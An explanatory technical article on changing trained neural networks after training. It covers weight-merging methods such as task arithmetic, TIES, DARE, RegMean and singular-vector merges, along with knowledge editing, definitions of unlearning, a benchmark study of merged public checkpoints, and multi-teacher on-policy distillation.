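# Merging models and representations, and how merging relates to editing and unlearning

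## Background: three ways to change a trained model

Model merging, knowledge editing and machine unlearning are techniques for changing a neural network after training. Merging combines several trained models into one. Knowledge editing changes what a model states about a particular fact, such as who holds a political office after an election. Unlearning removes either the influence of certain training data or an ability that the developer does not want the model to have. Developers use all three to avoid the expense of retraining a model from scratch. With each technique, a change made for one purpose can alter unrelated behaviour, because a neural network does not store separate subjects in separate parts. A developer who makes several changes would like to add, replace and remove each one without affecting the others. How far that is possible depends on how the model stores what it has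 learned.

### Inside a trained model

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes on the results. A large language model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone changes them. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations, and they differ from input to input. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector (ordered list) of activations that encodes the input there.

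Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the effect of layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

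h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the input from the layer below, and h′(ℓ) is that input plus the output of attention. Both parts of the layer add to a running sum, and every later layer takes its input from that sum. A change to an early layer can therefore affect all the layers above it.

The feed-forward part matters most for stored facts. It consists of two matrices (tables) of weights with a simple nonlinear function between them; in the original transformer, this function replaces negative numbers with zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that these layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and describe the layers as a kind of memory. Each row of the first matrix is a "key" that responds to certain inputs. Each key has a matching "value" in the second matrix, and the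 layer adds that value to its output in proportion to how strongly the key responds. To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a time range. However, a layer's output usually combines many of these key-value memories. A typical input activates hundreds of them per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

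Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of data for one task or domain. The model they start from is the base model, and the fine-tuned copy is a specialist. Subtracting the base model's weights from the specialist's, one by one, gives what Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named a task vector:

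τ = θ(specialist) − θ(base)

It has one entry per weight and records everything that fine-tuning changed. Adding τ to the base model gives back the specialist.

A full task vector is as large as the model itself. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced a much smaller update, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B has as many rows as W₀ but only r columns, and r (the rank) can be very small. For GPT-3, where W₀ has 12,288 rows, a rank of one or two can suffice. With a rank of four and adapters on only some of the attention matrices, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. To switch tasks, a developer subtracts BA, which restores W₀, and adds another adapter, B′A′.

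This exchange is a small example of what modular architectures are meant to let people do, which is train, add, replace or remove parts independently. *ModuleFormer* (2023) is one attempt to build such a language model, using a mixture-of-experts design in which a small router picks the modules that process each token. The paper lists several expected benefits. The model runs only some of its modules on a given input. Developers can assemble the modules relevant to one domain into a lighter model, or add new modules for a new language. Fine-tuning should also cause less forgetting, because it updates only the modules in use. An ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its weights on every input, is not designed to provide these benefits. LoRA adapters fall somewhere in between. Two adapters are separate files, but once both are loaded they act on the same activations, and nothing in the file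 format keeps their effects separate.

### Merging, editing and unlearning defined

Merging produces one model from several by combining their weights or, in some methods, their internal features. The simplest version averages the weights. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts merging with an ensemble, which keeps and runs all the models and combines their answers. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. The original models normally need a common base model, because averaging can otherwise mix unrelated weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so two networks trained from different random starting points may keep the same feature in different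 places. Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly preserves the order of the units.

Knowledge editing has a narrower target. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit as the replacement of the object. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. Four measures apply:

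- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- **Generalisation:** it also gives the new answer when a user words the question differently.
- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same as before.
- **Portability:** it draws the consequences, for example when a user asks which country the tower stands in.

Ilharco and colleagues use "editing" for any intervention after the initial training, which would include merging, but researchers who work on knowledge editing use it only for changes to particular facts.

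Unlearning is harder to pin down. The strict definition starts from a training set D and a forget set F, the part of D whose influence should go. What remains is the retain set. In exact unlearning, the procedure yields the same model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Since training involves chance (the starting weights and the order of the data vary), "the same" means the same probability distribution over models. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions be close. A common way to state this, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, uses two small numbers ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

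Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With ε = δ = 0 this is exact unlearning. The gap between the two notions is large in practice. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the only known way to unlearn exactly from networks of the usual kind is to retrain all or part of them, while for most approximate methods nobody knows the values of ε and δ. Developers then have to rely on tests.

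Under either definition, a model may still answer questions about the forget set correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". Only a model trained on that picture would call it a chair, so removing the picture should change the answer. If the forget set is instead one of thousands of ordinary cat pictures in the training data, a retrained model will still recognise the cat, and so should the unlearned one.

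Many projects aim instead to remove a whole subject or ability from the model, including whatever it could infer from data outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for that aim and call the removal of particular examples "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the reverse, that "machine unlearning" should mean only the retraining standard and that other aims should go by names such as suppression, editing or refusal. The distinction affects how to interpret a result, because a model that refuses every question on a topic will score well on a test that counts wrong answers, even if the training data influence its weights as much as before.

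The three operations overlap. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning as a special branch of editing. It adds that merging methods transfer poorly to unlearning, because merging usually combines tasks that do not conflict, whereas forgetting and retaining do.

Merging, unlearning and editing developed separately. Song and Zheng trace merging to two findings from 2018, that paths of low error connect separately trained networks and that averaging snapshots from one training run improves the result. Cao and Yang coined "unlearning" in 2015, and privacy law, especially the European right to be forgotten, motivated most of the early work. Editing borrows from the linear associative memories that Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022)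 uses these memories as its model of how a transformer stores facts.

### The three operations on one linear layer

A single linear layer is enough to show what merging, editing and unlearning have in common. Such a layer turns an input vector x into the output Wx, where W is its weight matrix. Take two vectors u and k and add to W the matrix u kᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th number in u and the j-th number in k. The output on x then changes by

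u (k·x)

where k·x is the dot product: multiply the matching entries of k and x and add up the results. The vector k determines which inputs the update responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output.

Real updates have this form too. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restate a result known since the 1960s that a linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, equals its initial weights plus a sum of such terms, one for each training input that passed through it. The input serves as k and the error signal as u. Fine-tuning therefore adds a long sum of u kᵀ terms to a weight matrix, and a LoRA adapter of rank r is a sum of r such terms.

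Suppose update A has k = (1, 0) and update B has k = (0, 1). On the input (1, 0), A adds its full u and B adds nothing, because the dot product of B's k with that input is zero. If B's k is instead (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but a different direction, each update disturbs the other. B adds 0.6 of its u on the input (1, 0), and A adds 0.6 of its u on B's new input, (0.6, 0.8).

Merging adds such updates together. Unlearning subtracts one. Editing chooses a k that matches the representation of a single fact's subject, and then computes the u that produces the desired output v:

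u = (v − Wk) / (k·k)

Meng and colleagues use a refined version of this formula that also accounts for the other inputs the layer commonly receives. In all three cases, interference comes from overlap between inputs. If the k of one update is perpendicular to every input that another update is meant for, adding or removing the first does not affect the second. But in a layer whose inputs have 4,096 entries, at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to each other, so with more updates than that, some must overlap.

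Overlap also explains why subtraction can fall short of exact unlearning, even in this simple setting. Suppose a developer installs A and then fits B, with k = (0.6, 0.8), so that the layer outputs exactly v on B's input. A already contributes 0.6 of its u to that output, so B's u supplies only the remainder. If the developer later subtracts A, the output on B's input becomes v minus 0.6 of A's u. If A had never been installed, B would have been fitted differently and the output would be v. The subtraction removes A's term but leaves the adjustment made to B to account for A, which would not have been needed without overlap.

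### Why one layer does not settle the matter

A real network stacks many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so changes that do not interfere in one layer may still interfere in the whole model. Suppose A and B each change two successive layers, and their inputs do not overlap in the lower one. A's output from the lower layer still becomes part of the upper layer's input, where it may line up with B's k. Attention can also create interference by carrying B's effect on one token into the vector of a token that B left alone.

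Attempts to prevent interference by keeping updates perpendicular have had mixed results. *LoRI* (2025) builds LoRA adapters with nearly perpendicular weight matrices, which reduces interference in merging but can leave a small, non-negligible amount. The linear example shows part of the reason. The dot product of two updates, treated as long lists of weights, is (u_A·u_B)(k_A·k_B), which is zero if the outputs are perpendicular, even when both updates respond to exactly the same inputs. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enforced strict perpendicularity between adapters of the sort used to generate an object in a chosen style, and found that the adapters' meanings still did not separate cleanly. *PermDoRA* (2026) compares ordinary adapter merging with a method that accounts for the angles between adapters, and reports virtually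 identical results. It suggests that interference arises mostly from shared nonlinear representations and interactions in later layers, which angles between weights do not capture.

Ren and colleagues offer a more specific account for knowledge edits. They measured how much the representations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, vary in different directions. In layer 30, the largest spread was over a hundred million times the smallest. An edit that shifts the representation slightly in a nearly constant direction can exceed all the normal variation in that direction, and later layers receive the distorted result. This identifies a weak point but does not by itself prove damage, since, as they acknowledge, such directions need not carry anything important.

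However, *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives evidence that adding two task vectors to one base model produces features that are approximately the sum of the features each would produce alone. To that extent, a deep network behaves like the single layer above, which helps explain why simple addition works as often as it does.

A whole model is free of interference when it meets a condition called weight disentanglement. Yang and colleagues explain that each direction of change in the weights must affect the model's behaviour only on its own region of inputs, and these regions must not overlap. Ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce this. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune a linearised version of the model, in which the output depends linearly on the weight changes, but doing this for all the weights takes more computation than ordinary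 fine-tuning.

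## Merging models by averaging or adding their weights

### When an average of two models works

Averaging two models produces a set of weights that nobody has trained. For the result to be useful, the loss (the error that training reduces) must be low at the midpoint between the two models as well as at the models themselves. A point on the straight line from model θ₁ to model θ₂ has the weights

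θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₁ + α θ₂

with α between 0 and 1, and the plain average lies at α = 1/2. The loss barrier is the highest loss anywhere on this line, minus the higher of the losses at its two ends:

barrier = max over α of Loss(θ(α)) − max(Loss(θ₁), Loss(θ₂))

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is zero or close to it.

Song and Zheng consider a shared base model the most important reason why fine-tuned language models have this property. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so the specialists stay in the same region of low loss, or basin, as the base model. For two specialists and their average, they give the bound

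Loss(θ_avg) − ½ [Loss(θ₁) + Loss(θ₂)] ≤ (β/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance cuts the possible damage to a quarter. For models that lie far apart, the bound permits almost any loss, and specialists that have gone through long further training can indeed be too far apart to average.

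Linear mode connectivity is a weaker guarantee when the models do different tasks. Suppose θ₁ is a maths specialist and θ₂ a translation specialist. The loss on maths problems may rise steadily along the line from θ₁ to θ₂. There is then no barrier, because no point on the line is worse than θ₂, but the midpoint is still worse at maths than θ₁. A low barrier therefore means that the average will not be much worse than both models on a task, but the average may still lose some of each specialist's skill.

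Networks trained from different random starting weights are also harder to merge because their hidden units can be in different orders even when the networks compute the same function. For example, suppose network A has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Its hidden units compute relu(x) and relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output is the first minus the second, which always equals x. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also outputs x. A's weights are (1, −1) into the hidden units and (1, −1) out of them, while B's are (−1, 1) and (−1, 1). Averaging A and B makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

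A network with d hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^d equivalent orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for a single layer of ten units. Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2023, searches for the ordering of B's units that best matches A's. In each layer, it scores every pair of units, one from each network, by how similar their weights are. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, which solves this standard problem exactly, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorders B's units and their connections to fit. Because reordering one layer changes the match in neighboring layers, the method goes over the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing. Matching may still leave a barrier. According to Song and Zheng, the follow-up paper REPAIR found that activations inside the averaged network can have different statistics from those in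 either original, and that rescaling them removes part of the barrier.

Specialists from one base model do not need this step, and all the methods below assume a shared base.

### Averages and sums

The simplest merge is the uniform "model soup", which Wortsman and colleagues described in 2022:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

"Model soups" averages the weights of models fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings, where a developer would otherwise keep only the best model. It also proposes a greedy soup, which ranks the models by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best one, and works down the list, keeping each further model only if adding it does not lower the accuracy of the averaged model.

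Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, adds task vectors to the base model:

θ = θ(base) + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The scaling coefficient λ is a single number that the developer usually picks by testing several values on held-out data. With λ = 1/n the formula gives the uniform soup, and with λ = 1 every specialist contributes its whole update. (A negative coefficient subtracts an update, which is one way to attempt unlearning.)

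Choosing λ involves a compromise, which Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, make explicit. Give each task vector its own coefficient, and let the coefficients add up to 1. The merged model then differs from specialist t by

−(1 − λₜ) τₜ + (the sum of λⱼ τⱼ over all other specialists j)

The part with τₜ is shrinkage, the loss of some of the specialist's own update. The rest comes from the other specialists' updates. A plain average of twelve models keeps only a twelfth of each specialist's update. Raising every coefficient to 1 removes the shrinkage, but it also combines each specialist's update with the other eleven at full strength.

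If the merge is a sum with a fixed λ, the developer can later remove a specialist by subtracting its λτ, which leaves the other terms unchanged. Removing a model from an average is slightly less convenient because the coefficients of the remaining models change from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). In either case, the developer can remove the model's contribution to the weights exactly, but may not be able to remove its effect on behaviour as cleanly, because the updates interact inside the network.

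### Dropping, electing and weighting entries

The next group of methods tries to reduce interference before adding. Take two specialists of a model with only four weights, and let their task vectors be

A = (4, −1, 0.2, 3) and B = (2, 3, −0.1, −1)

The plain mean is (3, 1, 0.05, 1). On the second weight and the fourth, the specialists pull in opposite directions and partly cancel.

TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles such conflicts in three steps:

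1. **Trim.** Keep only the largest entries of each task vector, ignoring signs, and set the others to zero. If the method keeps three of the four entries, A becomes (4, −1, 0, 3) and B becomes (2, 3, 0, −1).
2. **Elect signs.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total. The totals here are 6, 2, 0 and 2, so the elected sign is positive wherever there is one.
3. **Average the agreeing entries.** For each weight, average only the entries that have the elected sign. This gives (3, 3, 0, 3).

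The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model.

TIES has discarded four numbers: the two tiny entries for the third weight, A's −1 for the second weight and B's −1 for the fourth. Losing the tiny entries hardly matters, but the other two may have mattered to the specialist that learned them. A's task vector lowers the second weight by 1, for example, while TIES raises it by 3. In this example, the merged vector is further from each specialist (about 4.1) than the plain mean is (about 3.0). It is also longer, about 5.2 against 3.3, because opposing entries no longer cancel. TIES therefore relies on each specialist not needing its small or outvoted entries. A developer also can't remove B by subtracting its task vector, as with a sum, because removing B changes the vote. The developer has to merge again from the stored task vectors.

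DARE (drop and rescale), from Yu and colleagues in 2024, sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, A might become (8, 0, 0, 6). Each entry keeps its original value on average over random draws, and because each output of a layer sums thousands of products, the errors tend to cancel. The thinned task vectors overlap on fewer weights, and the developer can then average them or pass them to TIES. Random dropping also adds noise, giving an entry of size τ a variance of τ²p/(1 − p), which is 9τ² at p = 0.9.

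Fisher-weighted averaging (Matena and Raffel, 2022) keeps every entry but lets each specialist weigh more on the weights that matter to it:

θⱼ = Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ

θᵢⱼ is the value of weight j in specialist i, and Fᵢⱼ is that weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight. Suppose a weight is 2 in one specialist, where F is 9, and 6 in another, where F is 1. The merged value is (9·2 + 1·6)/10 = 2.4, compared with a plain mean of 4. The method treats every weight separately, so it misses cases where two weights matter only in combination.

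RegMean (Jin and colleagues, 2023) works on one linear layer at a time and takes its inputs into account. It looks for the matrix W whose outputs come closest, in total squared error, to those of each specialist on that specialist's own inputs. The solution is

W = (Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ)(Σᵢ Gᵢ)⁻¹

where Gᵢ is the sum of x xᵀ over the inputs x that reach the layer when specialist i does its task. This formula connects directly to the single linear layer in the background section. If specialist A's inputs all point along (1, 0) and B's along (0, 1), RegMean takes the first column of its matrix from A and the second from B, and both specialists keep their outputs exactly. Plain averaging would have halved both updates in the same situation. If the inputs overlap, RegMean can only find the best compromise.

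TIES and DARE need only the models' weights. Fisher averaging and RegMean also need statistics computed on each specialist's data, which a model's publisher may not provide. Other methods learn the coefficients. AdaMerging learns one for each task vector, or one for each layer of each task vector, so that the merged model makes confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. *Expert Merging* (2025) learns a coefficient per layer so that the merged model's internal features and outputs match those of the specialists. An extended version, which gives the more important layers additional coefficients, sometimes outperformed a model trained on all the tasks' labelled data together.

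### Methods based on singular vectors

A task vector contains a matrix of weight changes for each layer. Singular value decomposition writes that matrix as a sum of terms σ u vᵀ. Each term has the form u kᵀ from the background section, with v in place of k, and the singular value σ gives its strength. The v's within one matrix are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's, but vectors from different specialists need not be perpendicular.

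TSV-Merge tries to create one. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) describe the procedure for T specialists in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each layer, the method keeps the strongest 1/T of each specialist's terms, so that the combined terms fit in the matrix. It puts all the u's side by side in one matrix and all the v's in another, then replaces each matrix with the nearest one whose columns are perpendicular. Finally, it rebuilds a single update from the adjusted vectors and the original singular values. Every specialist's terms now respond to separate directions, but the method has changed the vectors and dropped the weaker terms.

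Iso-C combines the task vectors, then decomposes each layer's matrix and replaces all the singular values with their mean, so values of 10, 1 and 1 become 4, 4 and 4. This is meant to keep a few strong directions, perhaps from a single specialist, from dominating the merge. Subspace Boosting is milder. It leaves the strongest values unchanged and raises the others to a cutoff.

### A test on public checkpoints

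Hitit and colleagues tested these ideas on published models. They took four language models with three to eight billion weights (two from the Llama family and two from Qwen) and downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each. These included a home-automation assistant, a theorem prover, a model that evaluates offers from a television show for investors, and several models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse requests. For each base model, they drew 15 random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, merged each subset with every method, and also merged all twelve. They scored the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

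The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points. Model Stock averages the specialists' weights and then moves the result back towards the base model, going further back when the specialists' updates differ more in direction.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
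| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TIES (published version) | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES (preprint) | −0.63 | −2.67 | −4.32 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. It beat the base model in about half of the merges of two checkpoints, 88% of the merges of four, and every merge of six or more, though mostly by less than one point. Only a quarter of the individual checkpoints scored higher than their own base model, and on average they scored 1.1 points lower, so the gains did not come from choosing strong checkpoints.

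The paper also reports that task arithmetic beats the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models, but that comparison is hard to trust because the published figures for Qwen3-4B contradict each other. In those figures, 75% of the individual checkpoints score higher than the supposed best one. The supposed best also scores 54.5, below the base model's 55.3, although three of the twelve checkpoints beat the base.

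The results for TIES changed completely between the preprint, *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (2025), and the published version, while the figures for task arithmetic, TSV-Merge and Iso-C stayed the same. According to the preprint's abstract, methods other than task arithmetic "typically result in significant performance drops". According to the published abstract, they typically bring no notable improvement. The researchers changed the scale of the TIES update, λ. For the published version, they tried a range of values, found that accuracy fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, and chose 0.1. The heavy TIES losses in the preprint almost certainly came from a larger value. The published wording fits TIES but understates the losses for TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which still grow with each increase in the number of models from six or eight upwards.

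The researchers' formula for task arithmetic sums the task vectors with every coefficient set to 1, but according to an appendix, the merging software normalised this sum by dividing it by the number of models. Task arithmetic, the winning method, was therefore a plain average of the checkpoints, the same as the uniform soup of 2022. Without normalisation, accuracy dropped quickly as λ grew, even within the usual range.

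The task vectors in the study were nearly perpendicular to one another, with a few exceptions among the Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints. The average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 29% as long as each one. The merged model therefore stays close to the base, and changing λ between 0.1 and 1.9 made almost no difference to its accuracy. TIES, by contrast, removes conflicting values that would have cancelled others, as in the example with four weights, so its update grows quickly with λ.

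A similar difference in scale may explain part of Iso-C's losses. Its merged models were at a distance of 100 to over 300 from the base, while those of task arithmetic mostly stayed within 50. Replacing singular values with their mean cannot make an update longer, so Iso-C must have started from something longer than the normalised average, most likely the plain sum. The researchers ran both Iso-C and TSV-Merge with λ = 1 and tested other values only for task arithmetic and TIES. Perhaps a smaller λ would have prevented the losses of these methods too, as it did for TIES. But even at its best, TIES gained almost nothing, and there is little reason to expect more from the others on such a collection.

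The experiment shows that a small step from the base model towards the centre of many fine-tuned models slightly improves general scores. The sixteen benchmarks do not test whether the merged model could still control a home or prove theorems.

### Why other studies report larger gains

Most papers on merging start from specialists that the researchers trained themselves, each on one clearly defined task, and measure how well the merged model does on those tasks. Hitit and colleagues think this accounts for the discrepancy, and ran a smaller experiment to check. They merged three maths models with three medical models and compared the result with merges of each group alone. With Qwen3-8B, the combined merge did almost as well in each subject as the single-subject merge, whichever method they used. With Qwen3-4B, the same was true of task arithmetic and TIES, but the gaps were larger for Iso-C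 and for task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting.

Scale also seems to help. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied models of up to 64 billion weights. Larger models merged better, and more specialists could be merged at once. Merges of eight large specialists often generalised better than a model trained on all the tasks together. The choice of method made little difference at larger sizes. This is consistent with the public-checkpoint study, in which elaborate methods did poorly, although that study's results were much less favourable to merging overall.

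Using clean specialists does not remove interference, however. In *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) took an image model trained to read photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and merged it separately with each of seven other specialists. Its accuracy on house numbers fell considerably, even after merging with the most similar specialist, which was trained on handwritten digits. They conclude that some information has to stay separate, and propose storing a compressed remainder for each task and adding it back when the task is identified. This takes about 1% extra storage.

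TIES and DARE may not beat a plain average even when the specialists are clean. Zhong and colleagues trained specialists in maths, code and science from the same small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and merged the same pairs using several methods. The table shows each specialist's score on its own subject, before and after merging with a specialist in another subject.

| | Maths, merged with code | Science, merged with maths |
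|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 35.5 | 48.4 |
| Plain average | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| TIES | 36.8 | 43.3 |
| DARE, then average | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| AdaMerging | 39.0 | 46.1 |

Maths and code helped each other with every method except DARE, which left the merged model slightly below the specialist alone. Maths and science got in each other's way with all four methods. Training one model on the mixed data of maths and science also left it below the science specialist, at 47.0, so the conflict does not arise from the merging arithmetic alone. Zhong and colleagues looked for its origin in the individual weights. For each weight they computed

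c = 2 |Δₐ Δ_b| / (Δₐ² + Δ_b²)

where Δₐ and Δ_b are the changes that the two specialists made to it. The value is 0 if only one specialist changed the weight and 1 if both changed it equally much. For maths and code, most weights were near 0. For maths and science, a considerable share had high values. This is a correlation across a handful of pairs, but it fits the picture of two updates competing for the same weights.

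The difference between clean specialists and arbitrary checkpoints therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Merging clean specialists offers more to gain because they have distinct skills worth preserving. But the size of the update seems to matter more than how a method chooses the update's entries, and a comparison between methods means little unless λ was tuned equally carefully for each.

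### Training specialists to merge well

A merging rule can only limit the damage from any conflict already present in the task vectors. Two methods from 2026 intervene earlier, by changing how the specialists are trained.

In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) took eight image classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model, kept the house-number specialist intact and gradually added the task vectors of the other seven. The specialist's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0% when all seven were at full strength. Its own task vector was never scaled down, so the loss came entirely from the ones added. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes a specialist's answers on its own task without accounting for how the same update affects other inputs.

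Their remedy, Resolving Interference, trains each specialist a little further before merging. The specialist starts from its existing task vector τᵢ, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

Loss(τ) = D(specialist i, adapted model), on inputs from task i
 + λ · D(base model, adapted model), on inputs from the other tasks

D measures the difference between two models' output probabilities. The adapted model should answer like the original specialist on its own task and like the base model on everything else, and λ sets the balance between these two aims. This λ is unrelated to the scaling coefficient of task arithmetic. The procedure needs example inputs from all the tasks but no correct answers. The developer can adapt each specialist separately, then merge the adapted task vectors with any of the usual methods.

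For the linear layer, the second loss pushes an update towards zero response on other tasks' inputs. The loss is computed from the output of the whole network, so it also captures interference that arises in later layers, which methods that only make weight matrices perpendicular can miss. In the house-number experiment, adding the seven adapted task vectors left the accuracy at 94.9%. Some interference remained between house numbers and handwritten digits, as expected for tasks with similar-looking inputs. The gains were smaller on language models, up to 2.9% over the strongest alternative.

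The protection covers only the tasks present during the adaptation. If a developer later adds a specialist for a new task, the older specialists will not have been trained to avoid interfering with that task's inputs, and they may need another round of training.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this dependence because their method trains each specialist without data from any other domain. They build on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights around which the loss stays low. At every step, it finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, and trains the model to do well even with that change. Merging also changes a specialist's weights, so a specialist that tolerates such changes should lose less performance when merged. Zhong and colleagues modify the technique to focus this tolerance on the weights that matter most. After a short warm-up, they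 record how far each weight has moved, then allow larger changes to the weights that moved most.

The researchers merged the resulting specialists by weighted addition. With maths merged in, the science model scored 53.5, compared with 48.4 for the science specialist alone and 45.4 for the average of ordinary specialists. Applying the same tolerance to all weights gave 50.2. Over all six combinations of source and target, the merged models beat the single specialists by 4.6 points on average, and by 4.0 points with a base model of four billion weights. Merging in a third subject raised the scores further, but did not improve plain averages of ordinary specialists. The method also outperformed competing methods when up to five other domains were merged into one target, and in a separate test with agents that search for information. The models had at most four billion weights, so it is unknown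 whether the gains carry over to much larger ones.

### Distilling several specialists into one model

Developers who want one model with many skills can also avoid weight arithmetic altogether. In distillation, a model called the student learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another model, the teacher. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses a separate teacher for each domain. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer. The specialist responsible for that kind of prompt then computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer, and training adjusts the student to reduce the sum

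Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)]

over the tokens yₜ. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers. The alternative is to fine-tune it on texts that the teachers wrote, but then, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, it never learns how to continue after the kind of mistake it makes itself.

At least six technical reports published between June and November 2026 describe this technique. Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, combines twelve specialist teachers in areas from mathematics and web search to safety and knowing when not to answer. Each teacher has 250 billion weights, too many for all twelve to fit on the accelerators together, so the system loads them one at a time. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, while the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) and the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) report four each. The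 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The OneReason report credits the technique to earlier work by DeepSeek and others.

Their reasons for training specialists separately resemble the arguments for merging. According to the MNN-Pocket report, reinforcement learning on all domains at once has to reconcile competing updates, and training on one domain after another makes the result depend on the order. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adds that carefully balancing the domains in joint training did not work well in practice. The method in that report closely resembles task arithmetic. The student learns from the difference between the log-probabilities of the specialist and those of the specialist's base model, and a task vector is the same subtraction done on weights instead of outputs.

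Developers also use weight merging in released models. Hitit and colleagues cite two from 2025, Cohere's language model Command A and IBM's Granite Embedding R2. In Command A, the merged specialists kept much of their ability in their own domains but did not exceed it. For Granite Embedding R2, IBM merged models trained for different objectives to obtain a strong teacher for distillation.

Distillation has its own forms of interference, because all the teachers train the same student and one domain can crowd out another. *Open-MOPD* (2026) attributes such imbalances to differences in answer length, unequal gaps between the student and its teachers, and outdated reward signals. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that a teacher's corrections are harder to use if the teacher and the student prefer different next tokens. Weight merging and distillation thus both favour specialists that have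 not moved far from a common starting point.

Zhong and colleagues compared distillation from both teachers with plain averaging. For maths and code, the results were practically the same, with both methods scoring 39.0 on maths. For maths and science, distillation did better, scoring 48.9 against 45.4 on science and 35.6 against 32.8 on maths. Further training can search for a solution that suits both subjects, whereas averaging is limited to what lies between the two specialists. The specialists trained to tolerate displacement beat both methods, though nobody has reported such a comparison for models the size of Solar Open 2.

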